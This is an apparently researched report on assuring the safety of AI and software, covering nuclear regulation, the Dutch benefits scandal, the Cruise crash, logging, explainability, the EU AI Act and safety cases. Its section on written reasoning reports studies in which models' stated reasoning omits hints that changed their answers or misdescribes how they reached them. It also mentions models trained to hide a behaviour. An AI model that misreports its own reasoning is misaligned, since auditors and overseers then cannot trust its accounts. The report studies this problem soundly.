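Bishop and Povyakalo report that the final primary system underwent 5,000 simulated demands, to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 99% confidence. A claim of one in 10,000 needs about ten times as many. By the formula used earlier for failure-free tests,

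(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,050

ONR puts the number of tests needed at about 46,000. At ten minutes each, they would take about 320 days. Relying on real demands instead is impractical, since a reactor with one demand a year would need about 46,000 years.

A protection system is unusually well suited to this kind of test. Engineers can identify the faults that should trigger it and estimate how often each occurs, which lets them choose representative demands. The system resets after each shutdown, so one test does not affect the next. The right answer is also clear, because every simulated fault should cause a shutdown, whereas the right answer for a model that recommends medical treatment is often not obvious.

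If the system fails during the test, engineers have to fix the fault and decide how much more testing to require. Littlewood and Wright (1997) show in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that restarting the same test can be too lenient. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of completing the roughly 4,600 demands required for that target without failure. If the repairs make no difference, it has almost a 10% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

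Littlewood and Wright instead count the earlier results as evidence. A failure on the 1,000th demand raises the next test to 5,635 failure-free demands. A failure on the 4,602nd lowers it to 2,033, because the 4,601 demands before it succeeded. Their rule assumes that a repair does not introduce a worse fault.

They describe a test at an unnamed reactor with the same number of demands and the same target as the test at Sizewell B, and they say the operator volunteered it outside the licensing process. Bishop and Povyakalo, however, include Sizewell B's test among the independent checks that the regulator required.

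The failure rates of two separately tested programs cannot simply be multiplied unless the programs fail independently. Suppose two different programs each pass 4,605 demands, and either one can shut the reactor down. Bishop and Povyakalo's worst-case method, which does not assume independence, adds the tests together. At 99% confidence, the pair's failure rate is then at most 4.605 ÷ 9,210, or one in 2,000. Assuming independence and multiplying the programs' individual limits of one in 1,000 would give one in a million.

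ONR still considers it an open question how to show that two complex computer-based systems will fail independently. When a plant needs protection that fails less than once in 10,000 demands, ONR expects the second layer to be a simple hardware system. It will consider two diverse computer-based systems only as a special case, with further analysis.

### What nuclear regulators say about AI

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) set out shared principles for AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which is not formal guidance. They know of no method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail, and they consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance.

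The 46,000-test calculation does not depend on how a system works inside, so it could apply to a neural network that no longer changes. But the testers would need representative demands, which are hard to define for a task such as interpreting images. ONR also treats a passing result only as support for the other evidence, so the independent team would still have to examine the software, and a neural network's code shows little about what it has learned.

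The regulators suggest making the surrounding system safe instead. For example, if an AI program sets the speed of a pump, a simple conventional limiter can allow only speeds that the safety analysis covers. The program can still choose the wrong speed for the moment, but only within that range. The regulators also recommend the simplest suitable technology, which may not be AI.

The regulators classify uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. A mistake by an AI that helps to design a safety system could be serious, but engineers have time to check the design. They may have no time to check an AI that adjusts a reactor's controls, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to limit the damage. The regulators also note that copies of one AI system at several reactors could fail from a common cause.

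AI used far from the reactor can still affect it. In the regulators' example, AI recommends less maintenance on the turbine, which then stops unexpectedly more often and forces the reactor to shut down. If this doubles the number of demands on a protection system, the system will fail twice as often per year, even though its failure rate per demand has not changed.

The NRC has also assessed whether its regulations and more than 500 guides can accommodate AI. It says the assessment, published in October 2024, found the framework generally sufficient. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, the contractor identified potential gaps in 71 guides. Many are worded as if a person will carry out a task, such as a periodic test. Others permit AI calculations but do not adequately explain how to evaluate them. The framework may therefore allow an AI application without giving reviewers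 a way to judge it.

Some of the NRC's current web pages use "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier ones used "AI". The term covers ordinary tools, including software that classifies event reports, so the change does not mean the NRC is assessing more capable systems.

The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) recommends isolating AI from safety-critical systems such as reactor control. It also notes that explainability (how well people can understand why a model gave an answer) usually takes priority over accuracy in safety-critical uses. The IAEA plans to cover the safety and security of AI in a separate publication.

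The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency had regulators, operators and technologists work through a mock safety case to examine how far explainability helps with AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they found explainability alone insufficient for uses with higher safety consequences. They emphasised defence in depth, for example by checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. An explanation can help an operator judge an alarm, but if the AI misses an anomaly, there is no alarm to explain. A separate physics model might still detect the anomaly.

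### What is in service

| Type of use | Example | Chance to catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Near the reactor | Adjusting controls or triggering a shutdown | People may have no time to intervene |
| Advisory | Predicting equipment faults or planning fuel loading | Staff can compare the advice with measurements |
| Paperwork | Searching records or drafting licence documents | Reviewers can compare the text with its sources |

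*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) reported that nuclear plants used AI only for purposes unrelated to safety. Two years later, the IAEA reported that most proposed applications were still in pilot phases. One model already in use predicts how much moisture the steam carries out of a boiling-water reactor. Too much moisture can damage the turbine and expose workers to more radiation. Operators use the predictions to plan fuel loading and schedule operation.

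### AI-drafted licence applications

AI may affect reactor safety sooner through paperwork than through control systems. In April 2026, Nuclear News reported that the US Department of Energy had completed a demonstration in which Everstar's AI tool generated one chapter of an NRC licence application.

Supporters of AI drafting expect it to save time, but how much sooner a reactor gets its licence depends on the rest of the process. Suppose an application takes 30 months, six for writing and 24 for engineering analysis and review. Writing it ten times faster would save 5.4 months, or 18%. To save much more, developers and regulators would have to shorten the analysis or the review, the stages in which they find safety problems.

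Critics object that AI drafting can weaken the independent scrutiny that nuclear safety depends on. Engineers often discover a gap in their reasoning when they try to write it down, and a fluent AI draft can hide that gap. The three regulators warn more generally in their paper that people who trust an AI system completely may stop checking its work.

Less careful or less independent checking can leave many more errors. Suppose a human-written draft contains 20 serious errors, the applicant's engineers catch 80% of them, and the regulator independently catches 80% of the rest. On average, 0.8 errors remain. If the engineers skim an AI draft with as many errors and catch only 40%, 2.4 remain, so the AI draft would have to start with a third as many errors to do as well as the human one. If the engineers and the regulator both rely on the same AI model to check the draft, and it misses the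 same 20% of the errors each time, four remain.

Applicants and regulators could end up using the same model. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC staff identified 61 possible uses of AI within the agency and judged that current AI tools could handle 36 of them.

The objection is weakest when AI reformats a completed analysis, because engineers can compare the draft with the original. It is much stronger when AI chooses which hazards to include, because a reviewer may not notice an omission. ONR's preference for different checking methods suggests that regulators should avoid reviewing an application with the same model that wrote it. Applicants could also put known errors into trial drafts and count how many their engineers find.

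## How decisions are traced, and what happens when they cannot be

When layered protection fails, investigators depend on whatever records the system and its operators kept. In the past decade, Dutch tax officials could not tell parents why a computer model had picked out their applications for childcare benefit, while engineers were able to reconstruct a robotaxi crash in San Francisco to within hundredths of a second. The robotaxi company's first reports to its federal regulator nevertheless left out the worst part of the crash.

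### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a state childcare allowance. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks later, which makes fraud easy. From 2011 the authority focused increasingly on catching fraud, partly for political reasons. It wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and ordered some to repay thousands of euros.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications staff should check. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model and described it in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Training on examples of correct and incorrect applications produced a scorecard, which gave points for each of a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Each month a program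 used the scorecard to give every application a risk score from 0 to 1 and passed the 100 highest to staff. Staff could hold up a payment and ask parents for proof, but they could not see which indicators had produced the score.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, one value added 8 points, the other subtracted 1, and a missing or unknown entry also added 8. The head of the benefits department told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk score, so the 8 points evidently went to foreign nationals. If the cut-off was 60 points and a foreign applicant had 62, a Dutch applicant with otherwise identical details would have had 53 and been paid without a check. The tax authority could have worked this out for any family if it had kept the month's cut-off as well as the scorecard.

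There are reasons to hide indicators from staff. A caseworker who knows why an application scored highly may look only for evidence that supports the score, and a leaked list would help fraudsters. But hiding them also meant caseworkers could not object to the use of nationality. Nationality matters to the allowance only because it affects whether someone is living in the Netherlands lawfully, and the model had no indicator for lawful residence.

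In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of benefits conceded that this statement had been wrong or incomplete. The main evidence came from eight scorecards, dating from March 2016 to April 2019. They showed that the nationality indicator was in use until October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The tax authority says it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had not documented any training before March 2016, so investigators could not confirm this for the first three years.

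The scorecards also show that the model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch. This contradicts a common account of the scandal, repeated in a news article in the AI Incident Database, that the system treated dual nationality as a big risk. Staff investigating organised fraud, not the model, looked up second nationalities. The same article describes a mother caught up in the scandal for reasons that are still unclear.

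The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully processing personal data.

A scorecard shows how a model treats one indicator, but not how a group of people fares overall. To measure the overall effect, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (NL Times, 2022) reports that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for some form of supervision. The gap was wider for the risk model alone. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, gives an odds ratio of 8.39 for 2014 and 5.74 for 2018. At the 2014 ratio, if the model selected 1 in 1,000 parents of Dutch descent, it selected about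 8 in 1,000 parents of foreign descent. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch nationals, so indicators other than nationality may have contributed to the gap.

Better records of the model would not have prevented the scandal, because the model only selected people for checks and much of the harm came from what officials did next. The anti-fraud team's odds ratio was 16.10 in 2014, about twice the model's. NL Times reports that a Dutch state commission has since recommended temporarily halting data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place.

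### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent's timeline comes from the car's recorded data and video:

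| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, the last moment at which braking could have avoided contact |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
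| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car moved off because the software classified the collision as a side impact. The software would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person, but its fallback for this less severe category was to pull over to the outermost lane. It used its last tracking data to locate the impact. The laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was sticking out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

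Exponent found no contributing hardware or software faults. The software's classification of the pedestrian had become intermittent before the impact, much as in Uber's crash in Tempe, but Exponent found that this did not affect the decision to pull over, because Cruise's rules for responding to a collision treated every object other than a vehicle as a person.

The logged data alone could not settle whether the car should have avoided her, because the answer also depends on the standard to which the car is held. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. The car sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would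 be out of the way in time. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

### What Cruise knew and what it reported

The car sent Cruise a three-second video within seconds and a 14-second one within minutes, but both ended before the dragging. Contractors working remotely in Arizona had connected in time to see the car pulling over, and a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. Even so, Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging that night. An engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the dragging had happened and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. A full 45-second video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but the system did not alert anyone until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

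More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that day. Cruise planned to rely on the full video to show the dragging, without mentioning it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the part that showed the dragging failed to play for NHTSA. Cruise sent the agency a copy of the video the same day but omitted the dragging from its written report and from another report ten days after the crash. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video.

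California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false record. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other failings. It did not find that staff had set out to mislead regulators.

Cruise's records of its staff's actions were much weaker than its records of the car. A forensic review could not establish which video employees had shown the DMV. The incident database logged who had opened it but not which photographs they had viewed. Koopman found no mention of a methodical procedure for preserving evidence such as the vehicle's configuration and communication logs. A comment from Stanford CIS points out that the law firm's review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves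 out GM's, although GM was also the firm's client.

### Tracing during development

Exponent could explain the car's second movement partly because engineers had written down how the car should respond to a collision. Developers of conventional software make such explanations easier by linking each requirement to code and tests. Suppose a monitor must warn the crew when measured visibility drops below 7.5 km. Developers would link that requirement to the line of code that makes the comparison and to tests at 7.4 and 7.6 km. They can then trace from requirements to code and tests to find anything they forgot to program or test, and trace back to find code that doesn't serve any requirement. If the limit changes to 8 km, the links show which code and tests to revise.

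A neural network has no line of code for a requirement such as coping with low sun. Learning assurance therefore runs the links through the data. This invented example is for the landing aid described earlier:

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Estimate the angle of descent to within 0.5° in all permitted conditions |
| Domain parameter | Sun from any direction, 0° to 60° above the horizon |
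| Data requirement | Images from at least 300 separate approaches towards a sun below 10° |
| Dataset version | Version 4, with the source and label of every image |
| Training settings | Program version, network design, learning rate and random seed |
| Model version | Version 7, with a fingerprint of its file |
| Test result | Worst error of 0.4° on a separate test set |

A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Changing even one of the model's stored numbers produces a different fingerprint, so engineers can check that the model on an aircraft is the one they tested.

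Suppose a pilot reports a wrong reading in glare. The aircraft's records identify model version 7, which is linked to dataset version 4. An engineer finds 12 approaches towards a low sun in that dataset instead of 300. The engineer then follows the links forwards from the dataset to identify every other model that may have the same weakness.

The chain breaks between the training settings and the model because it shows what went into training and what came out, but not which images produced which behaviour. Even if the dataset had included all 300 approaches, the network might not have learned to cope with glare, and only a test could show whether it had. An overall score can hide poor performance in particular conditions, as with the classifier that was much worse at night, so engineers need to record results separately for each important condition.

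Following the links backwards is also much less useful for a neural network. In conventional software, an unrequested function has its own code, which a reviewer can find, but a network that has learned to locate runways by a nearby road has no separate part that does this. EASA lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges of machine learning.

Correcting a mistake is harder too. If 300 training images have wrong labels, engineers have to retrain the model. Retraining can change its answers under any conditions, so they have to repeat all the tests. They should also archive the old model itself, because repeating the training with the same settings may not reproduce it exactly.

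The record of a dataset should include how each example got its label. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants both make mistakes in 5% of their applications. Officials check 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, and find 20 mistakes in the first and 5 in the second. If the developers count unchecked applications as correct, the first group will appear to make four times as many mistakes. A model trained on this data will send more of the first group for checks, and officials will then find more of that group's mistakes. An auditor who sees only the labels could not detect the problem.

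### Recorders and logs

Aviation has been recording how its systems behave in operation for longer than any other field. The flight data recorder on newer US airliners stores at least 88 kinds of measurement, including altitude, airspeed and control positions, and keeps the last 25 hours. Investigators of the Lion Air crash used such data to establish what the 737 MAX's software had done.

A separate recorder captures sound in the cockpit, but for many years rules required it to keep only the last two hours. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the audio of the event. European rules and a 2024 US law call for 25 hours of recording on new large airliners.

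Recorders in ordinary cars keep much less data. The long-standing US standard covers the five seconds before a crash, with speed, accelerator and brake readings twice a second, and a fraction of a second of the impact itself. In December 2024 NHTSA issued a rule to extend the pre-crash period to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. Neither version would have captured the dragging in San Francisco, which began 1.83 seconds after the impact. The stop before the dragging lasted 0.05 seconds. A recorder running at the time would have had a 10% chance of catching it at two readings a second, and a 50% chance at ten. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping also require a record of when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over, which helps to establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

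For machine learning, EASA wants developers to record the operational data needed to explain a system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the user, and to provide a way of retrieving it. The data should serve both routine safety monitoring and accident investigation. To let someone replay an AI system's decision, a log needs at least the following:

| What to record | Why | Example |
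|---|---|---|
| Exact inputs, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents | A small difference can change the output | Cruise's camera and laser data |
| Versions of the model, other software and reference data | Any of them may have changed since | The mislabelled map |
| Settings, such as thresholds and random seeds | The same score can lead to different actions | The monthly cut-off for checks on Dutch families |
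| Outputs, scores and alarms | Investigators can compare a replay with the original | The side-impact reading |
| Tool calls and their results | A web page or database may have changed | A search that a chat model ran |
| What people saw, did and answered | The person may have made the mistake | A remote worker's "No" about a school bus |
| Times from a common clock | The order of events can establish the cause | The alert about Cruise's video, sent four hours late |

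Rerunning a language model is often not enough to reconstruct a decision. These models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Fixing the random seed helps, but the rounding differences between computers described earlier can still change a word. If a task takes 20 steps and a rerun reproduces each step 99% of the time, the whole task comes out the same in 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of reruns. At 95% per step, this drops to 36%. The log therefore has to contain the original outputs and tool results, so that investigators can read what happened without recreating it.

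### Why a record is not an explanation

A log can show which inputs a model received and what output it produced. To explain the output, an investigator has to know which inputs would have changed it if they had been different. This was easy to calculate from the Dutch scorecard. For a large neural network, the most direct method is to change one input, run the model again several times and compare the results.

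Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this method for language models. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrongly described randomNum(10, 2) as returning values from 2 to 9; the true range is 2 to 11. To test whether the parameter names were misleading the model, the researchers' software replaced "max" and "min" with "a" and "b". The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers to the original prompt, but in only one of 30 after the change. An investigation like this costs $1 to $2, but it requires the exact prompt and the same model version, so it can't be done if the log doesn't record both.

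The researchers also tested whether tools that analyse a model's internal activity could replace such experiments. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that describe this activity in words. None of the tools improved the predictions in tests with two target models and agents from three companies. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had deliberately trained models to hide a particular behaviour, but those successes may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

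Training was more promising. Models that practised predicting how edits would affect their own answers got better at it, including on new kinds of prompts.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that this written reasoning is not enough to explain the answer without further checks. They call it faithful if it identifies all the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how those causes led to it.

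A common test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful adds a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". If the model changes its answer to match, the hint evidently mattered, and faithful reasoning would mention it. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the figure for reasoning models like these at under 20%, but concludes from earlier studies that they are still more faithful than models without reasoning training.

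A model's written account of how it reached an answer can be wrong even on simple tasks. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a calculation with something like a remembered table, which included an entry for adding numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In other cases, a model made an error in its written reasoning, such as giving the wrong length for one side of a triangle, then used the correct value in a later step without mentioning the change.

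Written reasoning can still be informative despite these results. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem, and they accept that reasoning can be faithful without including every internal step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. On other tasks it can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps producing text long after it has settled on an answer. Reasoning is therefore probably more informative about a long plan than about a quick judgement, such as whether to check a benefits application.

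Suppose that an improper factor, such as nationality, influences 100 of a model's 1,000 decisions, and the model's reasoning acknowledges it in 25 of them. An auditor who reads every log will find only those 25 and underestimate the problem by a factor of four. Suspicious passages are therefore worth investigating, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Researchers often give written reasoning more weight than this. Barez and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1,000 papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a central claim or method relied on the reasoning to reveal how a model worked. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers.

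### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act addresses cases like the Dutch one. The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in applying for a public benefit. The act's high-risk category includes AI used to grant access to essential services, select job candidates or control critical infrastructure. As published in 2024, the act requires three sorts of record for these systems:

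- **Technical documentation.** Before release, the provider must document the system's design, its training data, and its tests and their results. It must keep this documentation for ten years.
- **Automatic logs.** The system must be able to record events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- **Retained logs.** Providers and the organisations that use their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different.

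The act requires systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, to log at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it sets out what the logs are for but not what they must contain.

Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. The delay is one reason why the EU amended the act in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems:

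| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the act, such as public benefits, hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cars and aircraft are mostly subject to their own laws, so the logging duty would not apply directly to a robotaxi like Cruise's.

The documentation rule would have helped in the Dutch case, because the tax authority would have had to keep records of how it trained the model. The six-month minimum for logs is less useful against harm that comes to light slowly. The data protection authority received its first tip in April 2017 and first inspected the benefits department's systems two years later. By then, the tax authority could lawfully have deleted its logs of individual families' scores from 2017.

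The act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is debatable whether being selected for a check counts as such a decision, even if the check delays a payment that a family needs.

### The costs of keeping records

Detailed records can intrude on people's privacy. A robotaxi's cameras film everyone it passes, and a chat model's logs may contain medical or legal problems that users have told no one else about. Measures to protect privacy can also delay an investigation. At the Cruise crash, the contractor who photographed the scene was told to take the phone back to the company instead of posting the pictures in the usual online channel. The contractor believed the instruction was meant to protect the injured woman's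 privacy. The pictures reached the company's database at 2:23 a.m., nearly five hours after the crash.

Privacy can conflict with fairness. The Dutch tax authority broke the law by keeping data on second nationalities that it did not need. Yet the human rights institute could measure how the authority's actions affected parents of foreign descent only because it could identify which parents were of foreign descent. One solution is to let an independent body hold the sensitive data and link it to an organisation's decisions only for an audit.

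Storage is a problem mainly for video. A robotaxi with nine cameras, each producing 5 megabits a second, would record about 300 gigabytes in a 15-hour day, so a fleet of 1,000 would fill about 55 million gigabytes in six months. Saving only one minute around each of ten unusual events a day would reduce this by about 99%, but the car's software can only save the events it detects. Cruise's car detected the collision and gave its video priority, whereas a car that ran over someone without detecting an impact might save nothing. Also keeping a random sample of ordinary driving would give engineers some chance of finding events that the software misses. Text takes up much less space than video. A million exchanges with a chat model, at 10 kilobytes each, take up only 10 gigabytes.

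Companies also want to protect trade secrets. The public version of Exponent's report omits confidential business information, including the version of the software the car was running. Outsiders can follow the crash almost frame by frame, but they cannot tell which release was responsible or whether a later one behaves differently. A regulator could receive the full report in confidence and publish at least the version numbers, which would reveal little about how the software works.

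## How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a written argument that a system's limits, test results and traceability records together justify using it. Someone has to make that argument because the evidence does not settle the decision by itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They have since spread to military aircraft, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

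The top claim of a safety case is that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This claim is too broad to check directly, so developers divide it into sub-claims narrow enough for evidence to support. They must also explain why each piece of evidence supports its sub-claim, and why the sub-claims together support the top claim. This explanation is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template that places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. If a model fails a hacking test, that supports the claim only if there is reason to think the test was hard enough.

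A good safety case also records doubts, which engineers call defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) summarises Assurance 2.0, a method in which a defeater can challenge a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

### A small case for the landing aid

The landing aid described earlier can serve as an invented example. Its top claim is that the aid, with model version 7, is acceptably safe for daytime approaches to hard-surfaced runways in clear weather. The hazard is a wrong angle of descent that the pilot follows. The developers argue that the risk is acceptable if wrong readings are rare and pilots notice them in time. That takes four claims:

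| Claim | Evidence | Without the written limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: crews use the aid only by day, in clear weather and on hard-surfaced runways | Written operating domain, crew instructions and tests of the visibility monitor | Falls |
| Accuracy: within those limits, the reading is wrong by more than 0.5° on at most one approach in 1,000 | 3,000 independent test approaches without such an error | Falls |
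| Pilot: within those limits, pilots notice a wrong reading in time | Simulator trials with deliberately wrong readings | Falls |
| Identity: the aircraft carries the model that the testers used | Matching fingerprints of the two files | Stands |

If the developers never wrote the limits down, crews have no limits to obey. Nobody can show that the test approaches represent the conditions in which crews will use the aid, so the Accuracy claim fails too. The Pilot claim fails because the simulator trials assumed that the pilot could see the runway. The top claim then fails because it needs all four claims, and only the Identity claim still holds.

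Losing the fingerprints would do less damage. The test results would still be true of the file the testers had, but nothing would show that it was the file on the aircraft, so the Identity claim and the top claim would be unsupported. If the testers archived their file, engineers could restore both claims by comparing it with the one on the aircraft. Otherwise, they might have to repeat the 3,000 approaches.

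A defeater can undermine a claim even when all the evidence is in place. Suppose a reviewer finds that none of the test approaches was towards a low sun. If 2% of real landings are towards a low sun, and the aid might fail on all of them, the overall failure rate could be about 2%, or 20 times the limit. The developers can film approaches towards a low sun, or they can exclude these landings from the top claim. If they exclude them, they need new evidence that pilots obey the exclusion.

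Small doubts also add up. If assessors are 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

### Methods for learned systems

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the safety case for the machine-learning part of a system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template for that part of the argument, so they build the safety case as they develop the model. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports that the method has been used in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

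One important step is to turn a requirement for the system into one that testers can check on a model. In the York guidance's example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct positions. For the model, this means that the box it draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

The top claim in AMLAS is that the learned component meets the safety requirements assigned to it in a defined environment. The case explicitly assumes that those requirements are right, and the wider system's safety case must justify them. That assumption can hide a serious mistake. For example, the hospital model described earlier could have met a strict accuracy requirement even though it predicted cost instead of illness. AMLAS also focuses on supervised models that finish learning before release.

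UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, covers the whole product and gives developers long lists of topics to consider. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes it as non-prescriptive, and *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes that it sets no pass/fail criteria for safety. The scope statement in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* warns that the standard's lists are not exhaustive and that meeting its requirements may not be enough.

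According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case. A developer could therefore set an easy target, although a reviewer would be able to see it. The standard also strongly recommends adding up the risks across the whole vehicle. Otherwise, 100 hazards that each cause one death per billion miles might all look acceptable, even though together they cause one death per 10 million miles.

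The US Department of Defense has a broader framework, which covers whether a system does its job as well as whether it is safe. Its top claim, set out in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), is that a system used within its stated limits "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle".

Kapusta and colleagues want one case to combine evidence on safety, security, law and performance, because separate reviews can miss problems that involve more than one of these areas. For example, a safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts while a security team checks its software for known weaknesses. Neither would discover that doctored sensor data can make the robot move dangerously. In the framework's three phases, developers prepare for assurance, establish it and maintain it. Like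 UL 4600, the framework lets the people involved in each project decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A hot duct had ignited fuel that probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence (MOD) team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

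Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a careful one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fatal fire hazard was in both groups. BAE did not tell the MOD how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The MOD team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

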